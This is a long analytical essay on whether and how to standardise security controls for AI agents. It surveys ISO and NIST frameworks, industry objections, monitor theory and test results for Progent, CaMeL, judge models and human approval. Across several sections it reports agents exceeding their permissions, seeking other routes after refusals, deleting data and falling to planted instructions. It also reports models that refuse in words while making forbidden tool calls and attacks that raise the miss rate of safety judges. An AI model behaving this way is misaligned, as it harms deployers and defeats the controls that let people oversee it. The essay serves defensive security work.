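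ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, has much the same structure but applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It adds an assessment of how an AI system may affect people and society. Its annex covers matters such as data quality, event logs and the division of responsibilities between a company and its suppliers.

Both standards certify how an organisation manages risk, so neither certificate shows which payments an agent can currently make. The organisation sets the scope, which may exclude the accounts agent. Even if the agent is included, managers may have knowingly accepted a risk it poses. This is why, as Koch complains, a company can comply with ISO/IEC 42001 without having meaningful controls on its agent. SOC 2 reports, which many software buyers request, also concern an organisation's controls.

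ISO/IEC 27001 auditors can look beyond paperwork and ask for evidence, such as lists of who has access to what. But they check samples at intervals, while an agent's access can change whenever somebody connects a new tool. An access review at PocketOS would presumably have recorded the token used in the incident as one for managing web domains, because Crane believed it was. To find the mistake, reviewers would have had to test what the token could do.

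The ISO standards are still useful for agents because they require an organisation to put someone in charge of a risk and to keep reviewing it. ISO/IEC 27001 also lets an organisation take controls from any source, so a company could add controls from a future agent overlay to its existing management system and have its usual auditor check them. The certificate would then provide more information about the agent, though still less than testing the agent would.

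### Neither a program nor an employee

Critics object that existing controls assume either a predictable program or an accountable employee. A payroll program uses its permissions the same way every month, so a reviewer can read the code to see what it will do. An employee is less predictable but generally understands the limits of the job and can be fired for ignoring them. An agent chooses its own steps, as an employee does, but nobody can discipline it, and it may take hundreds of steps before anyone reviews them.

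Commenters on the NIST blog post made this objection. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools, or hand work to a second agent, until nobody knows whether it is still doing what the user authorised, even though each permission is valid. OpenAI's subscription renewal is a simple case of this. The post itself concedes that an agent with tightly limited access may still exploit a weakness or find a forgotten credential.

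Incident response has a similar gap. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the definitions of an incident in federal security law and NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. For example, an agent with a valid token can delete a database without breaking into anything.

Supporters of adaptation reply that overlays exist to close such gaps. NIST has already written one for industrial control systems, which behave very differently from office computers. In it, NIST warns, for example, that automatically locking an operator's screen may be unwise where an emergency calls for an immediate response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists an update to its incident guidance, SP 800-61, as future work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super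 Intelligence Training* (2026) already builds on that guidance and adds a definition for agents that exceed their limits without an attacker.

An overlay can fill a gap in an existing standard wherever someone can write down the missing rule. For example, it can require that credentials expire when the task ends, or that an agent not confirm its own deletions. Overlays address the problem of intent less well, but a new standard would have the same difficulty, so this is little reason to prefer one. Either could require a person to approve new commitments.

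A better reason is that overlays are not technical specifications. An overlay can require a company to control its agent's payments, but it would not normally define the fields of a payment request or exactly when a checker must refuse one. Two products could both follow it and be unable to read each other's approvals. Wu and colleagues' proposal defines these details for individual actions, and an overlay could refer to such a specification if one gained enough support.

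## The case against standardising now

The organisations that answered NIST's 2026 request mainly worry that a detailed or compulsory standard will arrive too early. Few oppose standards altogether. Cybersecurity Dive counted more than 930 submissions. Many of the objections come from trade associations and AI developers, who would bear much of the cost of any rules, so some suspicion is reasonable, but several of the objections are sound.

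### Freezing today's designs

TechNet (2026), an association of technology executives, warned that rigid rules introduced too early "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which techniques work best. Anthropic (2026) similarly told NIST that policy "should not ossify specific design paradigms". One of its examples is agents that hand work to other agents. If one agent reads invoices and asks a second to pay them, the second might or might not inherit the first one's permissions. Anthropic expects this to vary with the design, and companies are still trying many designs. A standard that picked one answer now could make it harder to adopt a better one later.

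The same premise can support the opposite conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit backed by AI companies, also calls agent security "nascent" but treats this as a reason for rigorous guidance. Waiting also does not keep the options open, because designs are spreading whether or not a committee has approved them. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, in late 2024, and companies across the industry adopted it within months.

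The usual answer to the objection is to specify outcomes. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms, wants the government to define the safety outcomes it requires and let companies decide how to achieve them. TechNet's list of outcomes includes preventing unauthorised tool calls and being able to roll back an agent's actions. For the accounts agent, the required outcome might be that no money reaches an unapproved payee. The harness, the bank or a design not yet invented could enforce that.

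A standard that sets an outcome is less exact than a specification, so it doesn't guarantee that different companies' products will work together. Testers also need a way to measure the outcome, and Anthropic says the field has no agreed measure of how much agent security is improving.

The objection that it is too early to standardise is also much stronger against some requirements than others. The best way for agents to delegate to each other may well be different in a year, but a rule that an agent can't confirm its own deletions will probably stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how the agent works.

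### The price of frequent revision

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by the AI agent certifier and insurer AIUC, calls the speed of the technology the main challenge for standard-setters, since capabilities change significantly every few months. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose standards made of separate modules with version numbers, so that a committee can revise one part without changing the rest.

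*Delegation Rights* (2026) describes the risk threshold for certifying an agent as *K̄ₜ* = *K̄*(*Iₜ*), where *Iₜ* is the information available at time *t*, including known vulnerabilities, new capabilities, patterns of abuse and the cost of compliance. The threshold can change when this information changes, which in practice means regular reviews plus extra ones after important events. If researchers found an attack that defeated a common type of payment check, the certifier could tighten the requirement without waiting for the annual review. The formula does not specify how far the threshold should move.

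Frequent revision makes a standard less stable. A vendor that certified its payment checker in March might have to test it again in June. A customer whose contract names the March version would have to decide whether to renegotiate, and products built to different versions might stop working together. After a loss, a court would have to establish which version applied when it occurred. Faster revision also leaves less time for comment, which favours companies that can pay people to follow committees full time.

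A sensible compromise would keep the core requirements fixed for several years and put the attacks used in testing in a separate list, since they go out of date fastest. When the list changed, vendors would usually have to repeat only the tests. For new attacks that reveal a flaw in the design itself, *Delegation Rights* proposes notice, time to fix the problem and a right of appeal, with immediate suspension if the danger is severe.

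### What a certificate can hide

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's focus on security "dangerously incomplete", because a technically secure agent can still do great harm that no infrastructure control would prevent. The Box Commons builds credentials for agents, so it has an interest in widening the subject, but Anthropic's examples support the point:

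- A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is allowed to read.

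Each of these agents stayed within its permissions. A tester could truthfully certify that the permissions worked, and a buyer could take the certificate to mean the agent was safe.

Certificates also go out of date. TechNet points out that vendors update models, add tools and change instructions, so "static compliance approaches can quickly become outdated". And buyers may misunderstand what the assessor examined. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) classes AIUC's agent standard, AIUC-1, as mainly an assessment of whether an organisation's safeguards exist and operate, although the standard also includes independent technical testing.

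A certificate could state its limits: the version and tools tested, the attacks tried, and the fact that nobody checked whether the agent understands its instructions. TechNet also recommends continuous evaluation, with repeat tests for known weaknesses and periodic simulated attacks. These measures don't help a buyer who looks only at the logo. But many buyers now rely on vendors' advertising, as Crane did at PocketOS, so buyers who trusted a certificate would not always be giving up careful judgment.

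A better reason for delay is that the tests are immature. CCIA says in a filing that methods for evaluating agents "are in their infancy" and that the lack of standardised testing is a significant barrier to adoption. That suggests standardising the tests before issuing certificates.

### Small firms and open-source projects

ACT (2026), which represents small software developers, asked NIST not to turn agent security into "a compliance regime that only the largest firms can meet". It cited a Reuters report that some small suppliers were considering quitting the defence industry because of the high costs, uncertainty and shortage of auditors surrounding the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification.

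If an assessment cost $50,000, a company with $1 million in annual revenue would spend 5% of it, while a company with $1 billion would spend 0.005%. An open-source project may have no revenue. TechNet fears "pay to play" schemes in which an agent needs an expensive certificate or a place in a proprietary registry before other companies will trust its identity. Even reading the standards can cost money. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that international and European standards bodies fund themselves by charging for access to their documents.

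ACT's remedy is a baseline that most developers can meet, with stricter requirements for agents that have more authority. An assessor would look at what the agent can do, how tightly its environment confines it, what data and privileges it has, and who oversees its more serious actions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) instead calls for disclosure duties that take account of a developer's size. Authority is the better test for execution controls, since a payments agent from a three-person company can lose as much of a customer's money as one from a large vendor. However, the three-person company would then have to pay the full cost of compliance.

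Free testing software and example code would reduce that cost. Wasi and colleagues also argue that small firms suffer most from the lack of a common standard, because they have to satisfy different rules in each country. ACT does not estimate what an agent standard would cost, which would depend largely on whether it required an outside audit.

### Rules that suit their authors

Large vendors can afford to help write a standard, and may write one that fits their own products. Wallsten and Oh Lam give agent identity as the clearest example. Several companies are promoting their own ways of identifying agents, and whichever NIST chose would become the default that everyone else had to build for. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think such capture is a major problem yet, because the companies that responded to NIST sell many different products, including models, cloud hosting and monitoring tools,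 and none is powerful enough to dictate the result.

TechNet warned of reduced competition and dependence on single vendors, and Anthropic warned of intermediaries that could charge agents for access to websites. Wallsten and Oh Lam understate this concern by saying that only ACT directly raised the effect on competition.

*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space* reports concern that the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act may represent large companies better than citizens and small firms. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends funding to help under-represented groups take part. Funding would help, but a small firm would still lose the time of any engineer it sent to the committee.

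Self-interest can also shape the case against formal standards. Anthropic urges NIST to accept industry foundations as credible standard-setters, citing the Model Context Protocol, which it wrote and then donated to the Linux Foundation. Where no formal standard exists, large vendors can set the rules through their products. A standard that specifies outcomes gives them less room to do this, because rivals with different designs can also comply.

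### Hospitals, traders and programmers

CCIA argues that rules made for one kind of AI or one setting can "create, rather than reduce, harm" when applied to another. TechNet contrasts an agent that drafts marketing copy with one that changes live databases or starts financial transactions.

Even a requirement as basic as a stop button has different consequences depending on what the agent does. A person can usually halt a coding agent with little harm. Halting a trading agent halfway through a set of linked trades could expose its owner to price changes, and halting a hospital agent could delay a patient's medicine.

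According to Cybersecurity Dive, two US banking associations asked NIST to include guidance for banks on secure dealings between counterparties. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) records an event at which Austin Mayron, acting director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said the center would hold separate listening sessions for health care, education and finance. At the same event, Ellie Sakhaee of Google proposed regulating the uses of agents rather than the underlying models.

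But the needs of different sectors overlap a good deal. Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard told the event that the company has four guardrails for payments by agents: verify the agent, protect the credentials, make sure the consumer has clearly authorised the purchase, and keep a traceable record. A hospital could use nearly the same list for prescriptions, with a doctor giving the authorisation. This overlap favours a common core with sector supplements over a separate standard for every industry.

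### Judgment instead of limits

Another objection is that effort should go into improving models' judgment instead of standardising external controls, because rigid limits block useful work and better judgment would reduce the need for them. BSA, a software trade association, told NIST that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with rules, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Anthropic supplies the best evidence for this view. Requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of using an agent, and after hundreds of prompts people may click "yes" without reading. A model that can detect its own uncertainty can ask at more useful moments. In Anthropic's data, Claude sought clarification on 16.4% of turns in the hardest tasks, more than double its rate in the easiest. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve actions automatically about twice as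 often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. A standard that required approval of every action would hinder these experienced users without necessarily improving their supervision.

The 16.4% figure shows that Claude asks more often when tasks are harder, but Anthropic acknowledges that it does not show that Claude asks at the right moments. Anthropic also does not want companies to rely on the model alone. It warns that "security architectures that depend on perfect model behavior will eventually fail", and says that the harness and the environment in which an agent runs determine how much damage a failure does. Firm outer limits can also give an agent more freedom. For example, a coding agent that works on a disposable copy of a database needs few approvals. The Frontier Model Forum, TechNet and CCIA all want fixed controls combined with defences that rely on a model's reasoning.

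The remaining objection mostly concerns details such as when an approval prompt appears. Anthropic expects such controls to be hard for outsiders to standardise, and fears that any specific technical requirement will be "too narrow to be broadly useful or too broad to be practically effective". That is plausible for the design of a prompt, but much less so for a rule that an agent must have no unchecked route to live data.

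### Making deployers pay

Liability would avoid the need to agree on designs in advance. If the company that deploys an agent has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to choose good controls and to change them as the technology changes. CCIA notes that consumer protection law already covers unfair and deceptive practices involving agents. ACT would place liability on those who know enough about a risk to reduce it, who may be developers as well as deployers.

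It can be hard to establish who is liable. According to Rosanes (2026) in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the customer will blame the developer, and the developer will reply that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. The argument over PocketOS went much the same way. Liability also doesn't help a deployer find a danger it doesn't know about, such as Crane's token, and the threat of a large claim is a weaker deterrent to a company that could never pay it.

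Insurance could cover such claims, but insurers have not settled how their policies should treat AI. Rosanes reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies that were never designed for them. AIUC sells specialist cover, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. Some insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly, while others exclude it. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use a standard US form to exclude certain injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies.

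*Distributional AGI Safety* argues that standards help insurers, investors and buyers price technical risks. Stricter liability would therefore probably increase demand for a standard.

### Sector regulation and voluntary guidance

Sector regulators know their industries and can compel companies to act. They can also move faster than international committees, according to Danielle Gilliam-Moore of Salesforce, who spoke on the same panel as Sakhaee. But they do not cover every industry. Replit, Cursor and Railway sell software tools and hosting, which have no close equivalent of a banking regulator, and a hosting company's interface may serve both a clinic and a car-rental firm.

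Voluntary guidance without certification is the more popular alternative. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) wants flexible guidance suited to the "nascent stage" of agents. CTA itself writes standards, and its recent CTA-2114 covers prompt injection, untrusted tool outputs and other threats, but lets each organisation adapt the controls. Anthropic would like NIST to collect and share evidence about incidents and about which controls work.

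The free-market research group CEI (2026) proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It also wants an antitrust safe harbour, so that rivals can work together on security without fear of prosecution. Both ideas could produce evidence that a later standard would need.

Guidance is easy to revise, but careless companies can ignore it. *Governance by Design* (2026) observes that no single body can enforce voluntary compliance when agents work across organisations and countries. Without verification, buyers also can't tell which vendors have followed the advice. That matters to vendors too, since Riggs and colleagues found that respondents widely agreed that security concerns are holding back adoption.

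Waiting is harder still where a law already relies on standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that several of the draft standards meant to support the EU's AI Act are incomplete, and that those for risk and quality management are not expected to go into much detail about agents. Until the standard on conformity assessment is finished, companies can't know exactly how to use the others to show that they comply.

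## What execution controls can and cannot prevent

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that execution controls work. If they don't, it hardly matters who writes the standard or when. Theory and experiment both suggest that controls work well against failures that someone can describe exactly in advance. They help partly or not at all against other failures, and some of the strongest designs make an agent noticeably less useful.

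### What a checker has to go on

When the accounts agent proposes a payment, the checker receives the name of the tool, its arguments (an amount and an account) and perhaps a history of earlier calls. It can also look up facts such as the list of approved suppliers. None of this shows whether the invoice is genuine or whether the user would want to pay it. The company could let the checker consult a delivery record, but the check would then rely on whoever filled in that record.

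Giving a checker more to read can also make it easier to fool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the material the agent has read, which may contain instructions planted by attackers. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular one, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

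A control that checks each call separately can miss a violation spread over several calls. Suppose a person must sign off any payment above €5,000, and the agent pays €12,000 in three instalments. If each instalment is below the limit, all three go through without sign-off. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that examines the whole sequence of calls before it allows the next one. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues argue that AgentSpec and Progent, two research systems that check calls one at a time, lack the memory of earlier calls needed to catch such cases. If the agent runs a script, however, VIGIL has no record of what happens inside it and can miss violations there.

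### Failures that rules stop, limit or miss

Anthropic gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it may overstep while trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. A fixed rule applies equally to all four because it tests the action, not the motive. Koch wants exact rules based on facts available before the action, and also asks how much human judgment a rule needs and how hard the harm would be to undo.

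Rules can block payments to unapproved accounts, payments that would exceed a daily limit, and unapproved deletions of live data. But they have to cover every way an agent could take these actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents look for another path after a refusal.

Other failures happen within the agent's permissions, where a rule can only limit the damage. If an attacker takes over an agent that may pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 a day, the rule won't prevent every bad payment, but the company can't lose more than €5,000 a day and will know where the money went. Rules can likewise only limit the damage from overreach within an agent's permissions, which practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also reported.

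A rule cannot detect a convincing false invoice from an approved supplier, or a misunderstood request that leads to an ordinary-looking action. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, left two attacks out of their tests for a related reason. Both attacks steered an AI travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who controls the hotel information could change it, and that even a person could not detect this. Leaving the attacks out was fair for testing their system, but their results do not cover this kind of deception.

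### What a monitor can enforce in principle

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and halt it. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. The argument has three steps:

- The monitor has only the present run to judge, so the policy can't depend on what would have happened in other runs.
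- It can't foresee later steps. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it, even if the program was about to put things right.
- It must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if *Γ* is the set of acceptable runs and *σ* is a run, *Γ* is a safety property when

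*σ* ∉ *Γ* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀*τ*: *σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *Γ*.

In words, every unacceptable run goes wrong by some step *i*, after which no continuation *τ* can make it acceptable.

Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if it tries to send a message. A company could use the same rule to stop an agent from emailing anyone after it has opened the payroll file.

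Halting an agent cannot enforce a policy such as "every approved invoice is eventually paid". However long the agent delays, it might still pay later, so it never definitely breaks the rule. A 30-day deadline would make a breach detectable, but halting the agent on day 30 would not pay the supplier, so someone would still have to notice the missed payment and act.

Keeping information secret is harder still. Whether an email reveals something about salaries can depend on what the agent would have written had the salaries been different, and a monitor has no access to those other runs. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no email at all after the agent opens the payroll, but this also blocks harmless emails. Blocking harmless actions is the basic reason why protection can make an agent less useful. In the extreme case, a rule that forbids every action is never broken, but the agent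 can't do any work.

### What Ray proves for agents

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this line of work to agents that use tools. A gate decides before each irreversible call whether to allow it, block it or substitute another. Ray asks for two things at once: no forbidden sequence of effects ever happens, and the gate never interferes with a sequence that complies. For any policy *P* that permits at least something, a deterministic gate can achieve both exactly when

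*P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; *Π*].

Good(*P*) is the set of histories that have not yet broken the policy. *Π* is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts given to the gate, and *T* is the set of tests it can make on data. RA is what a gate can recognise with a finite set of states, some stored values and a counter for each item it tracks. A daily payment cap falls within RA because the gate can keep a running total for each recipient and day, and allow a payment of *v* only if *spent* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the cap. The rule "After the user withdraws access, send nothing" also falls within RA.

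A gate can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't retrieve the money once it has been sent, and blocking the payment would disrupt runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is useful for much the same reason, because it gives somebody time to cancel a deletion before it becomes irreversible.

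The theorem assumes that the yes-or-no facts are always right. A payment cap also needs a tamper-proof clock. Another of Ray's examples, a ban on emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list, violates the first assumption because a fallible judge has to decide whether an email contains personal information. The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent does after a refusal.

Ray warns that if a policy language lets rules use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything. A program can always determine this if counters only go up and a few other restrictions apply. The restricted language still covers caps, quotas and withdrawn access, so a standard would lose little by adopting it.

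### When the checker can be wrong

For a judge that makes mistakes, every reduction in missed violations requires at least some minimum increase in wrongly blocked actions. Ray proves that combining judges, or wrapping them in more software, can't lower that minimum without new information. Even a small miss rate matters over a long task. If an attacker makes *H* independent attempts and the judge misses each with probability *β*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*. With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, the chance is 64%.

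Ray tested 23 judge models on 132 written instructions. When Ray set one of the better judges, Google's Gemma-2-9B, to miss no more than 10% of violations, it wrongly blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything, partly because the sample was small and included only 35 violations. More worryingly, adding a short piece of text raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

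Ray also had judges screen a working agent's calls, running 949 episodes with each judge. A judge with 3 billion parameters cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected the agent's work, but had no clear effect on attacks. When Ray compared 389 episodes with and without the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it. Blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, so a company can't predict how well a judge will work just by running it on old logs.

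### Progent and AgentSpec

Progent relies on rules instead of a judge. For each task, a language model writes a list of permitted tool calls, including limits on their arguments, and ordinary software blocks any other call. As the agent learns more, the language model may propose changes to the list. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but somebody has to approve any that add them. A planted instruction may therefore fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add permissions without that approval.

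Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading material with planted instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would struggle to spot these tools too, although their own handwritten rules cut the rate to zero.

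These results assume a user who approves every request for wider permissions, so the protection does not depend on an attentive person. The small loss of useful work is also plausible, because only 6% of the changes needed approval. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran Progent with hand-written rules and reported no successful attacks. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, though it would presumably have failed some of the remaining tasks even without Progent.

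AgentSpec lets a developer write rules that specify a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that AgentSpec prevents more than 90% of unsafe executions.

### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, another design from 2025, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. One model writes a program for the whole task from the user's request and descriptions of the tools. For the accounts agent, the program might be "read the invoice, extract the payee and amount, check the supplier list, pay". A second model reads the invoice but has no tools. A fraudster's text can't add a step to the program, but it can still supply a false amount. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and lets a company write policies on how the agent may use that value.

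*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates to others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks. But on a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's program must be written before any data is read, which makes it hard to adapt to surprises. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL much slower than lighter defences.

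All the attacks that still succeeded exploited delegation. One agent correctly treated some text as untrusted, then included it in a request to another agent, which took the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with an untrusted source has this weakness, even if every agent in it is individually secure. Schneider had found that a program watched by several monitors has to satisfy all their policies. CaMeL's protection doesn't combine this way because each copy watches a different agent and nothing tracks the text that passes between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

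| Control | Successful attacks, without → with | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on a separate benchmark |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.0% | A further 3.2 points lower |
| Ray's 3-billion-parameter judge | 4.7% → 0.4% | 25.4% → 18.0% of tasks |
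| Ray's 7-billion-parameter judge | 4.7% → 3.2% | 25.4% → 24.3% of tasks |

The rows use different models and tests, so they don't rank the controls. The starting rates matter too, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models resist these attacks much better by themselves. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against an unprotected Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and cite large-scale testing in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model, so these low rates don't show that external controls are unnecessary. The benchmarks also cover only attacks, and PocketOS lost its database without being attacked.

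### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most safety tests check whether a model's text refuses a harmful request. Cartagena and Teixeira also checked the model's tool calls. In February 2026, they gave six models mock tools and tried to persuade them to misuse protected data such as patient records. The 17,420 scored runs included some legitimate requests.

With ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the runs designed to mislead it, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Much of Claude's lead came from not using tools at all. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. Telling the models to check authorisation first helped a great deal; GPT-5.2's avoidance rate rose from 31% to 73%. But in about 5% of the runs with that instruction (219 runs), a model refused in its text and still made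 a forbidden call. When the instructions encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused.

Cartagena and Teixeira then added a rule-based checker. With ordinary instructions, it reduced leaks of personal data by between 6 and 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not measurably reduce attempts at forbidden actions, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. The rules also flagged 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests, a rough indication of how much useful work the checker could disrupt.

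In one run, Claude's reasoning identified the request as manipulation but then proposed to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission", and Claude made calls for four production passwords and keys. The checker blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded. A company can't assume that a cautious model makes the checker unnecessary, because the model may make unsafe calls on the assumption that a checker will block them, even when there is no checker.

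### How well people approve

People who approve an agent's actions can also make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct evidence. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The true gap between the testers and the classifier may be smaller, because the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic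 was preparing to make the classifier its default. But the gap would have to be much smaller for routine approval to look like a strong control.

Many people stop reviewing what their agents do. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

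People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it.

The classifier does not fully replace human review. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

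### Which position the numbers favour

The results on delegation are the best new argument for a common standard. If one company's agent passes work to another's, both have to separate instructions from untrusted data in the same way, so they need a shared technical specification, which an overlay would not normally provide.

Progent essentially applies least privilege afresh to each task, so its results favour extending existing standards. An agent overlay could capture much of the benefit without a new standard if it required narrowing access for each task instead of just recommending it.

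People who favor waiting to set a standard can cite the approval figures. A standard written in 2025 might well have required a person to approve each risky command, making a weak control compulsory. The amount of useful work lost by using CaMeL also appears to fall as models improve, which is a reason not to prescribe that design yet. This reasoning doesn't apply to payment caps or deletion limits, because the theory behind them has been stable for 25 years.

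It is less clear how much useful work a business would lose to these controls. Shi and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues used benchmark tasks, so the loss could be higher or lower than their averages at a company whose agent handles unusual invoices all day.

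## Whether earlier safety and security standards reduced harm

A control can pass every test and still prevent little harm if companies install it badly, switch it off or never adopt it. A common standard is supposed to make these failures less likely. Among earlier standards, a short list of basic controls probably helped, while elaborate product evaluations achieved less than their cost would suggest. The evidence is poor in both cases, mostly because few of the people running these schemes measured harm.

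### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks over the internet. It has five requirements: firewalls, secure settings, accounts with only the access each user needs, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. A government department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) own the scheme, and the company IASME runs it. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment, which a board member signs and an assessor reviews. A higher level adds independent testing. Certificates last a year.

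There is decent evidence that the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites a study of 20 small and medium-sized firms with 137 vulnerabilities between them. The five controls fully dealt with 69% of them and partly dealt with another 29%.

The evidence that Cyber Essentials certification reduces harm comes mainly from insurance claims. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later put the difference at 92%, based on data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, cited the 92% figure as proof that the scheme improves security.

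Fewer incidents among certified organisations don't prove that certification reduced harm, because careful organisations are more likely to certify and would probably have had fewer incidents anyway. Certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme, rating the likelihood between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. They may have overstated that likelihood, but they were also more worried about attacks than uncertified organisations were.

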